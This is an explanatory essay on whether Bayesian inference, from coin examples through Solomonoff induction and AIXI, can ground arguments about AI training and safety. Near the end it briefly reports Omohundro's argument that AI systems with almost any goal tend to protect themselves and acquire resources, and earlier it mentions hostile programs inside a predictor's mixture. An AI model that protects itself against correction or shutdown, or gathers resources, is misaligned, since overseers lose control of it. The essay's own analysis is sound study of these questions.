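# Probabilistic Inference as a Foundation for Thinking about AI Learning and Safety

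## Probabilistic inference and three claims made for it

Probabilistic inference means assigning probabilities to the possible explanations of data, then revising them as more data arrive. Its central formula, Bayes' rule, is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, two years after his death. Statisticians use the rule to estimate unknown quantities. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and treat it as the standard for all reasoning from evidence, and some think it also describes how neural networks train.

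These larger ideas matter to AI safety because people have used them to argue about what sort of system training is likely to produce and to propose safer systems. The main proposal is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a design for a machine that predicts and explains by Bayesian means and has no goals of its own. How well supported these arguments and proposals are depends on what the mathematics covers.

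### Bayes' rule on one coin

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a candidate account of how the data arise, and it has to assign a probability to every possible observation. Before seeing any data, a reasoner gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $P(h)$, the prior. The probability that $h$ gives to the data $D$ that actually turned up, $P(D \mid h)$, is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of $h$ after the data:

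$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

The denominator is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, so the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

Take a coin with an unknown chance $\theta$ of landing heads. Every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis, and a uniform prior treats them all alike. Ten tosses give eight heads and two tails. A coin of bias $\theta$ produces that particular sequence with probability $\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$, which is the likelihood. The prior is flat, so the posterior has the same shape, scaled to have area one:

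$$p(\theta \mid D) = 495\,\theta^8(1-\theta)^2$$

This curve peaks at $\theta = 0.8$, the most likely bias and also the plain frequency of heads.

The Bayesian forecast for the next toss, called the posterior prediction, is the average of the forecasts under every hypothesis, weighted by the posterior. The more obvious forecast, 0.8, relies on a single hypothesis and ignores the rest of the curve, which is wide (its standard deviation is 0.12) and skewed towards lower values.

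$$P(\text{heads next} \mid D) = \int_0^1 \theta \cdot 495\,\theta^8(1-\theta)^2\,d\theta = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75$$

Pierre-Simon Laplace found the general formula in the eighteenth century. After $s$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, as though the reasoner had already seen one extra head and one extra tail. For 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, this gives 0.799, almost the same as the raw frequency of 0.8. The difference matters a lot after ten heads in ten tosses. The most likely bias is then 1, which rules out tails, while the posterior prediction still gives tails a probability of 1/12.

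The forecast also depends on the prior. Suppose someone starts out believing the coin is fair, with a confidence equivalent to having already seen fifty heads and fifty tails. After the same eight heads in ten flips, they would put the probability of heads on the next flip at 58/110, or about 0.53. Bayes' rule determines how to get from the prior to the posterior, but not which prior to start with.

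The reasoner ends up with a whole distribution. Using the mass of the Higgs boson as an example, the Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) points out that a posterior contains both the most likely value of an unknown and the remaining uncertainty about it. Ordinary machine learning mostly keeps the most likely value and drops the uncertainty.

### Ordinary training in the same notation

This notation also applies to a neural network that outputs probabilities. Its weights $w$, often billions of numbers, correspond to the coin's bias. Each setting of $w$ is a hypothesis, because it assigns a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ to every possible output $y$ for an input $x$. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

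Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and pretraining a language model means driving this quantity down. Added up over $n$ training examples, with each output independent of the others once its input and $w$ are fixed, it is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) = -\log P(D \mid w)$$

The right-hand side is minus the log of the likelihood, so minimising log loss is the same as maximising likelihood, which gives 0.8 for the coin. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) connects the same principle with classical statistics, which does not use priors, so the principle is not specifically Bayesian.

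Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss and acts as a prior. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log of the prior is $\lVert w\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which is the same penalty with $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$. Log loss plus weight decay is therefore the negative log of the posterior, up to a constant, and the weights that minimise it maximise the posterior.

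The correspondence is exact, but engineers choose weight decay because it helps, and hardly any of them mean it as a statement of belief. The formula above sums the loss over examples, while most training code averages it, which makes the matching prior variance $1/(n\lambda)$. An engineer who doubles the dataset and keeps $\lambda$ fixed therefore halves the variance of the prior, even though a prior is supposed to precede the data. The Gaussian also has its highest density where all weights are zero, and nobody expects that network to predict anything.

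Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, makes many small changes to the weights, each of which reduces the loss on a random sample of data. It produces one setting of $w$ rather than averaging predictions over many settings. Even if that setting is the exact peak of the posterior, the result is analogous to 0.8, not to the 0.75 that averaging gives.

### Why log loss favours the true distribution

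Suppose that for some input $x$ the outputs really occur with probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, and a model predicts $q(y \mid x)$. The model's average log loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log q(y\mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy depends only on the world, so no choice of $q$ can lower it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when the data come from $p$. It is never negative. Since $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive $u$, minus the divergence, $\sum p\log(q/p)$, is at most $\sum p\,(q/p - 1) = \sum q - \sum p$, which is at most zero because both sets of probabilities add to one. The divergence is zero only when $q = p$ everywhere, so only the true conditional distribution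 minimises expected log loss.

If a coin's real chance of heads is 0.8, a forecaster who states 0.8 has an average loss of 0.500 nats per toss (nats are the unit used with natural logarithms). Stating 0.75 adds a divergence of only 0.007, but stating 0.99 adds 0.429, because the occasional tail then produces a very large loss. The divergence is also asymmetric. Stating 0.8 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time adds only 0.18.

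Log loss shares this property with the other strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating their actual probabilities. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), is another such rule. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that strict propriety and recovery of the true conditional distribution are equivalent. This guarantee applies only to forecasters that reach the minimum expected loss. They also note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data, which matters for real models. Their theorem determines the best prediction only for inputs that the data distribution produces, and leaves predictions for other inputs unconstrained.

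And no prior appears anywhere in the argument. A reader who rejects Bayesianism entirely can accept every line of it.

### Uncertainty that data removes, and uncertainty that it does not

After ten tosses, the eleventh is still uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the coin's bias $\theta$, and more tosses would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance that remains even when the bias is known. Researchers commonly separate the two by taking the entropy of the posterior prediction and subtracting the average entropy that would remain if $\theta$ were known. For the coin, the epistemic part is $0.562 - 0.523 = 0.039$ nats. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is about 0.0005 nats, and the rest of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

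The distinction is less clear-cut than the coin example makes it look. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that researchers use each term for several different quantities. The subtraction above, for example, only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and they show that the estimate can be poor when data is finite. They propose starting with a decision and its loss, then asking how far new data would reduce the decision-maker's expected loss. Under this approach, the measure of uncertainty is entropy for log loss and variance for squared error.

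*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that which uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on the hypotheses under consideration. For example, if a machine alternates endlessly between heads and tails, a statistician whose hypotheses all treat tosses as independent will settle on a probability of one half and attribute the remaining uncertainty to chance. Once the statistician adds the hypothesis that the tosses alternate, that uncertainty can be eliminated.

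*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) presents a more awkward case for safety, which can be illustrated with two coins. The first is fair. The second has either two heads or two tails, with even odds, and the learner may toss only the first. The learner's uncertainty about what the second coin will show is $\log 2$, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. All of it is epistemic, since anyone who had seen the second coin would have none. Tossing the first coin never reduces this uncertainty, though one toss of the second would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data reduces and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. If a small fraction $\eta$ of the training data comes from the second coin, the learner needs on the order of $1/\eta$ examples before the uncertainty starts to shrink.

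How an AI system will behave in circumstances absent from its training is uncertain in the same way as the second coin. This uncertainty is also hard to detect from inside the system. Young proves that disagreement among separately trained networks, a standard practical measure of epistemic uncertainty, can fall to zero while the real uncertainty does not change.

### Three claims that get run together

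Somebody who calls a method, a machine or a person "Bayesian" may be making any of three claims.

The mildest claim is that Bayesian methods are useful tools, often the right choice in statistics and machine learning, without implying any theory of reasoning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist called this "weak Bayesianism" in 2017. What nostalgebraist called "strong Bayesianism" holds that Bayesian inference is the ideal of all good reasoning, in science as much as in statistics, and that people who reason well are doing it whether they realise it or not. Richard Ngo (2020), in *Against strong bayesianism*, quotes the distinction to make clear that he is criticising the ideal and not the statistical methods. Ngo worries that an idealised reasoner may be a different type of thing from a real one. As a statement of the ideal, Ngo cites the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that whatever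 approximation a reasoner uses, its successes and failures will be "explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory". The usual candidate for the ideal is Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable predictor that considers every computer program as a hypothesis and favours the shorter ones.

The claim that trained neural networks are approximate Bayesian learners is empirical, and neither label covers it. Someone could test it on a particular network, and it might hold for some networks but not others.

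Definitions of "Bayesian machine learning" do not settle which claim is being made. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who chose a doctorate in the field, uses a working definition that requires any one of three properties: the system uses Bayes' theorem, explicitly or implicitly; it quantifies the uncertainty of its estimates and lets its designers specify priors; or it keeps an internal state that new data can update without full retraining. Hobbhahn concedes that the last property is vague enough to include the pretraining and fine-tuning of language models. The definition is a sensible way to mark out a research area, but a system can meet it without having anything like a posterior, so calling a system "Bayesian" in this sense does not support any conclusion about how it will behave.

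The three claims are independent. A statistician can analyse a drug trial with Bayes' rule and have no opinion on language models. A network could approximate a posterior very well over a very poor set of hypotheses, and the result would not be ideal. Bickford Smith and colleagues show how much the tools can do on their own. Their account of uncertainty is decision-theoretic throughout, yet it treats Bayesian updating as one of several ways to get predictions from data, alongside deep learning and non-Bayesian ensembles. They add that an action can be Bayes-optimal, meaning best according to the agent's own beliefs, even when those beliefs match reality badly.

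Language models are trained to reduce log loss, which the true conditional distribution minimises. This alone does not show that a language model is a calibrated Bayesian forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration does not follow unless training gets close enough to the minimum and the model's inputs resemble those it was trained on. Calling the model Bayesian requires separate evidence that its single set of weights behaves like an average over many hypotheses.

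### What a safety argument needs from a framework

A framework can be a helpful way to think and still be a poor basis for a safety argument. To serve as that basis, it should pass three tests.

Theorems about probabilistic inference apply to real systems only if their premises hold for those systems. A theorem about the minimum of the expected loss applies to a trained network only to the extent that the network is near that minimum, and a theorem about posteriors applies only if something in the network, or in the procedure that produced it, works like a posterior.

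It also has to predict something that rival accounts do not. Almost any loss $L(w)$ can be turned into a negative log-probability by declaring the probability of $w$ to be proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, but we learn nothing about the network by doing so. In the coin example, the predictions do differ. After eight heads in ten flips, a system that averages over hypotheses under a uniform prior should give 0.75 as the probability of heads on the next flip, while one that picks the most likely bias should give 0.8. Still, an answer of 0.75 doesn't prove that a system averages over hypotheses, since a program that adds one to each count before dividing gives the same answer without containing any hypotheses.

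Finally, there has to be a bound on its errors. No real system will match the ideal exactly, so the analyst needs to know how much harm a given shortfall can do. KL divergence gives a limited bound. By Pinsker's inequality, a model within $K$ nats of the truth misjudges the probability of any event by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. At $K = 0.0002$ that is one percentage point, which is excellent for weather forecasts but too loose for rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a true probability of one in a million and the model assigns it one in a billion, this thousandfold error adds only about six millionths of a nat to the average loss, far too little to notice in training. For inputs of a kind that the training data never included, like the toss of Young's second coin, the training loss gives no bound.

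## The case for the ideal Bayesian learner

Strong Bayesianism is a claim about all good reasoning, so the success of Bayesian methods in statistics can't establish it. Its defenders rely instead on theorems that derive the rules of probability from a modest-looking requirement on a reasoner.

Defending the ideal Bayesian learner requires proving two claims about degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. The first is that credences at any given moment should obey the probability axioms: none is negative, a certainty gets 1, and if A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in each. Credences that obey the axioms are called coherent. The second is that someone who learns $E$ should adopt $P(A \mid E)$, their old credence in $A$ on the supposition of $E$, as their new credence in $A$. Philosophers call this conditionalization, and Bayes' rule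 is the formula for carrying it out.

### The Dutch book

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.60 in rain tomorrow and 0.60 in no rain. They would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. If they buy both for 1.20, exactly one pays out, and they lose 0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.40, a bookmaker could buy the same two tickets from them for 0.80 and collect 1.

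A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti later developed it. Whenever someone's betting prices break the probability axioms, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against that person. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. The argument also needs the converse, because there would be little point in obeying the axioms if doing so didn't protect against a guaranteed loss.

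To get from betting prices to rational belief takes three premises:

1. A person with credence $q$ in a proposition regards $q$ as a fair price, for buyer and seller alike, of a ticket worth 1 if the proposition is true.
2. A person who regards several bets as fair one at a time regards the whole package as fair.
3. Credences that make a certain loss look fair are irrational.

Critics have attacked all of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers the objections in detail. People can decline to bet. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. The possibility of a loss also proves little because, as the philosopher Alan Hájek points out, incoherent prices make a certain *gain* possible too, if the other party takes the wrong side of each bet.

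Ramsey's wording suggests a better reading, in which the bookmaker only illustrates an existing fault. Someone with incoherent credences makes choices that depend on how the options are described. The person with the two rain tickets values the pair at 1.20 when they think of the tickets separately, and at 1 when they notice that together the tickets guarantee a payment of 1. These valuations are inconsistent even if nobody ever offers a bet. On this reading the argument mostly succeeds, provided that credences guide the valuation of bets in the standard way and that values add up. This is similar to the encyclopedia's conclusion that, with those idealisations, incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates options, though not necessarily a practical liability.

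The axioms also require full confidence in every logical truth. Someone who doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and assigns the theorem a probability of 0.9, is therefore incoherent and open to a guaranteed loss, yet it is hard to call that person irrational.

### Betting against a change of mind

None of this restricts how credences change. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking noticed in 1967 that a person's credences can be coherent on both Monday and Tuesday with no sensible connection between the two sets, and no bets placed on a single day will guarantee a loss. David Lewis found a way to guarantee such a person a loss by betting on both days, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973.

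Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to the barometer falling overnight, and 0.8 to rain if it does. But they plan to move their credence in rain only to 0.6 if they see that it has fallen. This evening a bookmaker sells them three tickets, each at a price they consider fair.

| Ticket pays out if | Payout | Price this evening |
|---|---|---|
| the barometer falls and it rains | 1.00 | 0.40 |
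| the barometer does not fall | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| the barometer falls | 0.20 | 0.10 |

They have spent 0.90. If the barometer doesn't fall, they collect 0.80 and are down 0.10. If it does fall, they collect 0.20 and still hold a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. They now value that ticket at 0.60, so they sell it back to the bookmaker at that price and are again down 0.10. If they had updated to 0.80, as conditionalization requires, they would have sold it for 0.80 and finished ahead, and the bookmaker would have had no guaranteed profit.

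Bas van Fraassen objected that the bookmaker has to know about the 0.6 in advance. If a person has no settled plan and just wakes up believing 0.6, the bookmaker can't arrange bets beforehand that guarantee a loss. So the argument counts against *planning* to depart from conditionalization, but leaves open whether someone without a plan has to follow it.

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, identifies a further assumption, that a plan must name exactly one response to each piece of evidence. In one example, a meteorologist thinks a hurricane will hit Panama City (60%), Pensacola (20%), Mobile (15%) or Biloxi (5%). When she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalization gives Panama City 75% and Pensacola 25%. Suppose her rule instead allows either 70/30 or 80/20, and she expects to end up with each half the time. The two average out to 75/25, so a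 bookmaker can no longer guarantee a profit by betting against her. Of the four standard arguments for conditionalization that Pettigrew examines, one requires the assumption and the other three avoid it only in some versions. Relying on the assumption is awkward for a theory that lets people start with almost any prior but allows only one way to revise it.

Another objection to arguments from bets spread over time is that they would also require people to defer to their own future credences. David Christensen imagines someone who has taken a drug that in an hour will convince him he can fly. He would be foolish to defer to that belief, though a bookmaker could profit from his refusal. A guaranteed loss from bets made at different times is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than a guaranteed loss from bets made at a single moment.

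### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox tried in 1946 to do without bets. Write $\text{Bel}(V \mid U)$ for the strength of belief in $V$ given $U$, and make no assumption that it is a probability. Cox's main premises were these:

1. Strength of belief is a single real number.
2. Belief in "not $V$" depends only on belief in $V$, through some function $S$.
3. Belief in "$V$ and $V'$" depends only on belief in $V$ and belief in $V'$ given $V$, through some function $F$.

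With some smoothness conditions on $S$ and $F$, Cox concluded that the numbers can be rescaled to obey the ordinary rules of probability, with $S(x) = 1 - x$ and $F(x,y) = xy$. The physicist E. T. Jaynes built a philosophy of statistics on this result, which remains influential. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) cites it as a proof that, under natural assumptions, probability is "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths".

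The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in 1999, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, that these premises are not enough. The proof requires $F$ to be associative, meaning that $F(x, F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y), z)$. Cox took four events, each contained in the one before, and calculated the belief in the innermost given the outermost in two ways. The two answers must match, so the equation holds, but only for values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ that occur together in such a chain, and a finite set of outcomes contains few chains.

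Halpern constructed a case with twelve outcomes whose beliefs follow an ordinary probability distribution, apart from a tiny shift $\delta$ in a few of them. In that case

$$F\!\left(\tfrac{3}{5}, F\!\left(\tfrac{5}{11}, \tfrac{11}{19}\right)\right) = F\!\left(\tfrac{3}{5}, \tfrac{5}{19}\right) = \tfrac{3-\delta}{19}$$

$$F\!\left(F\!\left(\tfrac{3}{5}, \tfrac{5}{11}\right), \tfrac{11}{19}\right) = F\!\left(\tfrac{3}{11}, \tfrac{11}{19}\right) = \tfrac{3}{19}$$

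The answers differ, so $F$ is not associative. Because multiplication remains associative under any change of scale, no rescaling can turn these beliefs into probabilities. Yet the beliefs satisfy all three premises, and $F$ and $S$ meet any reasonable smoothness condition.

In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern corrected one point by noting that Cox had seen the difficulty and explicitly assumed associativity in the 1946 paper. This assumption saves the theorem but makes it less impressive, because a smooth associative $F$ is already multiplication on some scale, which is a good part of what Cox set out to prove. Jeff Paris had a rigorous proof that avoids the assumption, but it needs beliefs so finely graded that the set of outcomes has to be infinite, so it doesn't cover a case like a roll of two dice.

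One could reply that nobody reasons only about two dice. Halpern grants that the theorem holds if a reasoner can always add irrelevant events, such as extra coin tosses, until the gradations are fine enough. In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper (2015) turn this idea into an axiom that a system of belief should remain consistent when we imagine the same situation repeated. Their version of the theorem covers the dice as well as infinite cases. The axiom excludes Halpern's example because, with several copies of the twelve outcomes, a chain with the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 does exist, taking one value from each copy. The two answers above would then have to be equal.

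The repair seems reasonable, and the premise about real numbers is now the more doubtful one. If every belief is a real number, then for any two propositions, either one is more credible or they are equally credible. But a person may have no view on how likely a war in 2060 is compared with a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040, and that isn't obviously a mistake. Cox's theorem also concerns beliefs *given* $U$, and doesn't by itself determine how to change one's beliefs on learning $U$. Jaynes filled this gap by separately requiring that a reasoner always use everything they know.

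### Accuracy

James Joyce, a philosopher, argued in 1998 that incoherent credences are bad for a reason unconnected with money: they are needlessly far from the truth. Measure the distance with the Brier score, adding up the squared gaps for all the propositions. The person with 0.60 in rain and 0.60 in no rain scores

$$(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.52$$

if it rains, and the same if it doesn't. Someone with 0.50 in each scores 0.50 either way. The second person is closer to the truth in every possible world, and the first could have worked this out without looking at the sky. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that beats it like this, and no coherent set has any such rival. The argument then needs only the premise that it is irrational to hold credences when an alternative is certain to be more accurate.

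This argument depends on how one measures inaccuracy. If we add up the gaps between credences and truth values without squaring them, the person with two credences of 0.60 scores 1.0 in either case, the same as the person with 0.50 in each. With three possibilities, some incoherent credences are certain to be more accurate on this measure than coherent ones. If exactly one of three horses will win, credences of 1/3 in each have a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever horse wins, while credences of 0 in all three have a total error of 1.

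Defenders have tried to show that the measure is not an arbitrary choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* lists several attempts. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew derive the Brier score from one set of conditions, and Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia derive it from another, while other conditions yield a broad class of strictly proper scoring rules. Strict propriety means that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score best, so a sceptic may complain that it assumes the conclusion. The example of the three horses partly answers this complaint. If a fair draw decides the winner, 1/3 in each is plainly the right state of mind, and a measure that counts against it whichever horse wins isn't measuring anything a reasoner should care about.

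There are versions of the argument for updating too. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy, as calculated from a person's prior credences. According to Pettigrew, the standard version of their argument also assumes that an updating plan allows only one response to each piece of evidence.

### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied rules for making decisions from data without referring to belief. His setup has a list of possible states of the world and a loss for each action in each state. A rule's risk in a state is its average loss over the data that state would produce. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Wald proved that, under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule minimises average risk for some prior over the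 states, so a statistician who uses an admissible rule acts like a Bayesian with that prior, even if they reject the use of priors.

With two states, we can see the reason by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks in those states. Choosing between rules at random fills in the area between their points, which makes the set convex. Admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. Each point on that edge has a straight line through it that touches the set without entering it, and the line's slope gives the ratio of the prior probabilities for which that rule is best.

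The phrase "for some prior" weakens this argument. For the coin that gave eight heads in ten tosses, estimating the bias by the frequency of heads, here 0.8, is admissible under squared-error loss. One prior that makes this rule optimal puts half its probability on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed one. Under that prior the rule never makes an error, and any estimate is equally good for mixed sequences because they have probability zero. So the rule counts as Bayesian for a prior that the data refuted once both faces had come up. Always estimating 0.5, whatever the data, also counts as Bayesian, for a prior that puts all its probability on a fair coin.

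When the unknown quantity is unbounded, an admissible rule may not be optimal for any proper prior. For example, the ordinary sample average is an admissible estimate of the mean of a bell curve with known spread, but it is optimal only in the limit of flatter and flatter priors. Wald's theorem is a strong reason to include Bayesian rules in any search for good ones, but it gives no reason to think that a system with good results has a prior inside it. The loss function also normally leaves out the amount of computation a rule requires.

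### Solomonoff's prior

All these arguments place almost no constraints on the prior, so a coherent person who updates correctly can still be certain of absurd claims. An ideal learner for every subject would need a prior that lets it learn from almost any source of data. The best-known candidate is the prior Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s.

Solomonoff induction takes as its hypotheses all computer programs that assign probabilities to sequences of symbols. The programs are strings of bits for some fixed universal machine, a machine that can run any program. Nobody needs to tell the machine where a program ends, because no valid program is the beginning of another, and this also keeps the weights below from adding up to more than one. A program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits gets the prior weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor is the weighted mixture

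$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}\, p(x_{1:n})$$

where $p(x_{1:n})$ is the probability that program $p$ gives to the first $n$ symbols. To forecast the next symbol, one divides the mixture's probability for the longer sequence by its probability for the shorter one. This is ordinary posterior prediction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give this construction and an equivalent one in which the machine runs on random bits.

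The main guarantee takes two lines to derive. Suppose the data come from a source $\mu$ whose shortest program has length $K$. That program is one term in the sum and no term is negative, so

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge 2^{-K}\mu(x_{1:n})$$

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 \mu(x_{1:n}) + K$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log loss in bits, so the mixture loses at most $K$ bits more than a forecaster who knew the true source from the start, however long the data sequence is.

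Suppose $K$ is 1,000 bits, the length of a 125-byte program. After a million symbols, the mixture has lost an average of at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol relative to the truth, and after a billion, at most a millionth. If the source is deterministic, the true program has no loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. For a random source, Pinsker's inequality gives a looser limit: the expected number of times the mixture misjudges the next symbol's probability by more than ten percentage points is at most about 34,700, however long the sequence.

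These are remarkable numbers for a predictor that starts out knowing nothing about its subject. But the bound limits only the total loss, not when the losses occur. A one-in-a-million surprise adds about 20 bits of loss, so a bound of 1,000 bits allows fifty such surprises, at any time. Some AI safety researchers worry that hostile programs within the mixture could exploit this.

The guarantee also requires that the source be computable, or at least that a program can approximate it from below. The predictor is not computable, because calculating the sum exactly would require knowing which programs eventually produce a given output, and no algorithm can determine that in general. The estimate rises as we run more programs for longer, but we never know how far below the true value it still is.

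The last condition is the choice of machine. A program for one universal machine will run on another with a translator, so $K$ changes by at most the length of the translator. The choice is therefore irrelevant in the long run, but it can matter for a very long time because a translator can be any length. For example, one can design a machine on which a short program predicts that the sun will rise every day until next Tuesday and never again, while a program predicting that it will keep rising takes a million bits. A reasoner using that machine would still satisfy every theorem in this section. Solomonoff's prior turns the problem of choosing a prior into one of choosing a programming language, about which most people's intuitions are more reliable.

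### AIXI, an agent outside its world

A predictor doesn't act. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's mixture with the theory of sequential decisions to define AIXI, which Hutter intended as a formal standard for general intelligence. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which contains an observation and a reward $r_t$. Its hypotheses are now programs that take actions as input and give probabilities to percepts. Write $\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$ for the mixture's probability of the percepts when the agent takes those actions. With a horizon of $m$ steps, AIXI chooses

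$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The AIXI formula works backwards from the last step. For every possible history up to that point, it finds the best final action. It then finds the best action one step earlier, assuming the final one will be the best available, and so on back to the present. This one-line formula expresses the full ideal by combining a prior over everything computable, exact updating and perfect planning.

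The prediction bound doesn't give an equally strong guarantee about behaviour, because an agent gets no data about actions it never tries. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI expect disaster if it ever departs from a fixed routine, so it keeps to the routine and never learns whether that expectation was right.

AIXI is also separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game could alter the player. AIXI interacts with its environment only through percepts and actions. It can learn that certain actions lead to low reward, but it cannot represent the possibility that something in the environment might rewrite its program or switch off the computer that runs it, as can happen to a real AI system.

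Putting AIXI in the world also creates a technical problem. AIXI considers only hypotheses that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself can't be approximated this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one AIXI meets another, its hypotheses no longer include the true environment. The Solomonoff bound then no longer applies, because the sum contains no program for the true source.

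Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct fix, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's original mixture to actions and percepts together, so the agent predicts its own behaviour by the same rules as everything else. Researchers had generally assumed that this fails, but nobody had worked out the details. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, the mixture never properly learns even a very simple environment in which each percept repeats the action before it. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero, whereas AIXI's usual mixture keeps it above a fixed positive number. This happens because hypotheses now also gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the actions, so some action sequences can keep weight away from the hypothesis that predicts the percepts correctly.

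The failure may be less serious than it sounds. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the mixture's forecasts at each step so that they sum to one also fixes the problem in every deterministic computable environment. Whether this works in stochastic environments is an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach developed in 2015 by researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gives AIXI and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can also consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The agent then belongs to the class of things it can reason about, and a program can approach the oracle's answers by successive guesses. But reflective AIXI still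 assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, modelling the agent as just a set of bits on the universe's tape. Their model captures every aspect of being part of the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

### How the rational agent entered AI safety

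The model of an agent with probabilities and utilities is older than AI. Ramsey's 1926 paper showed that someone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves *as if* they had coherent credences and were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Economists and statisticians developed the model after the Second World War, and AI researchers later adopted it to describe what they were trying to build.

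Early writing about dangerous AI made little use of Bayesian reasoning. I. J. Good's 1965 account of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, was openly speculative. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the change to the 2000s, when people worried about AI began to reason with decision theory and Bayesian tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation that became MIRI, proposed a "Friendly AI" that would refine its idea of friendliness by Bayesian updating. Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and become more rational. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the consequences of these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014).

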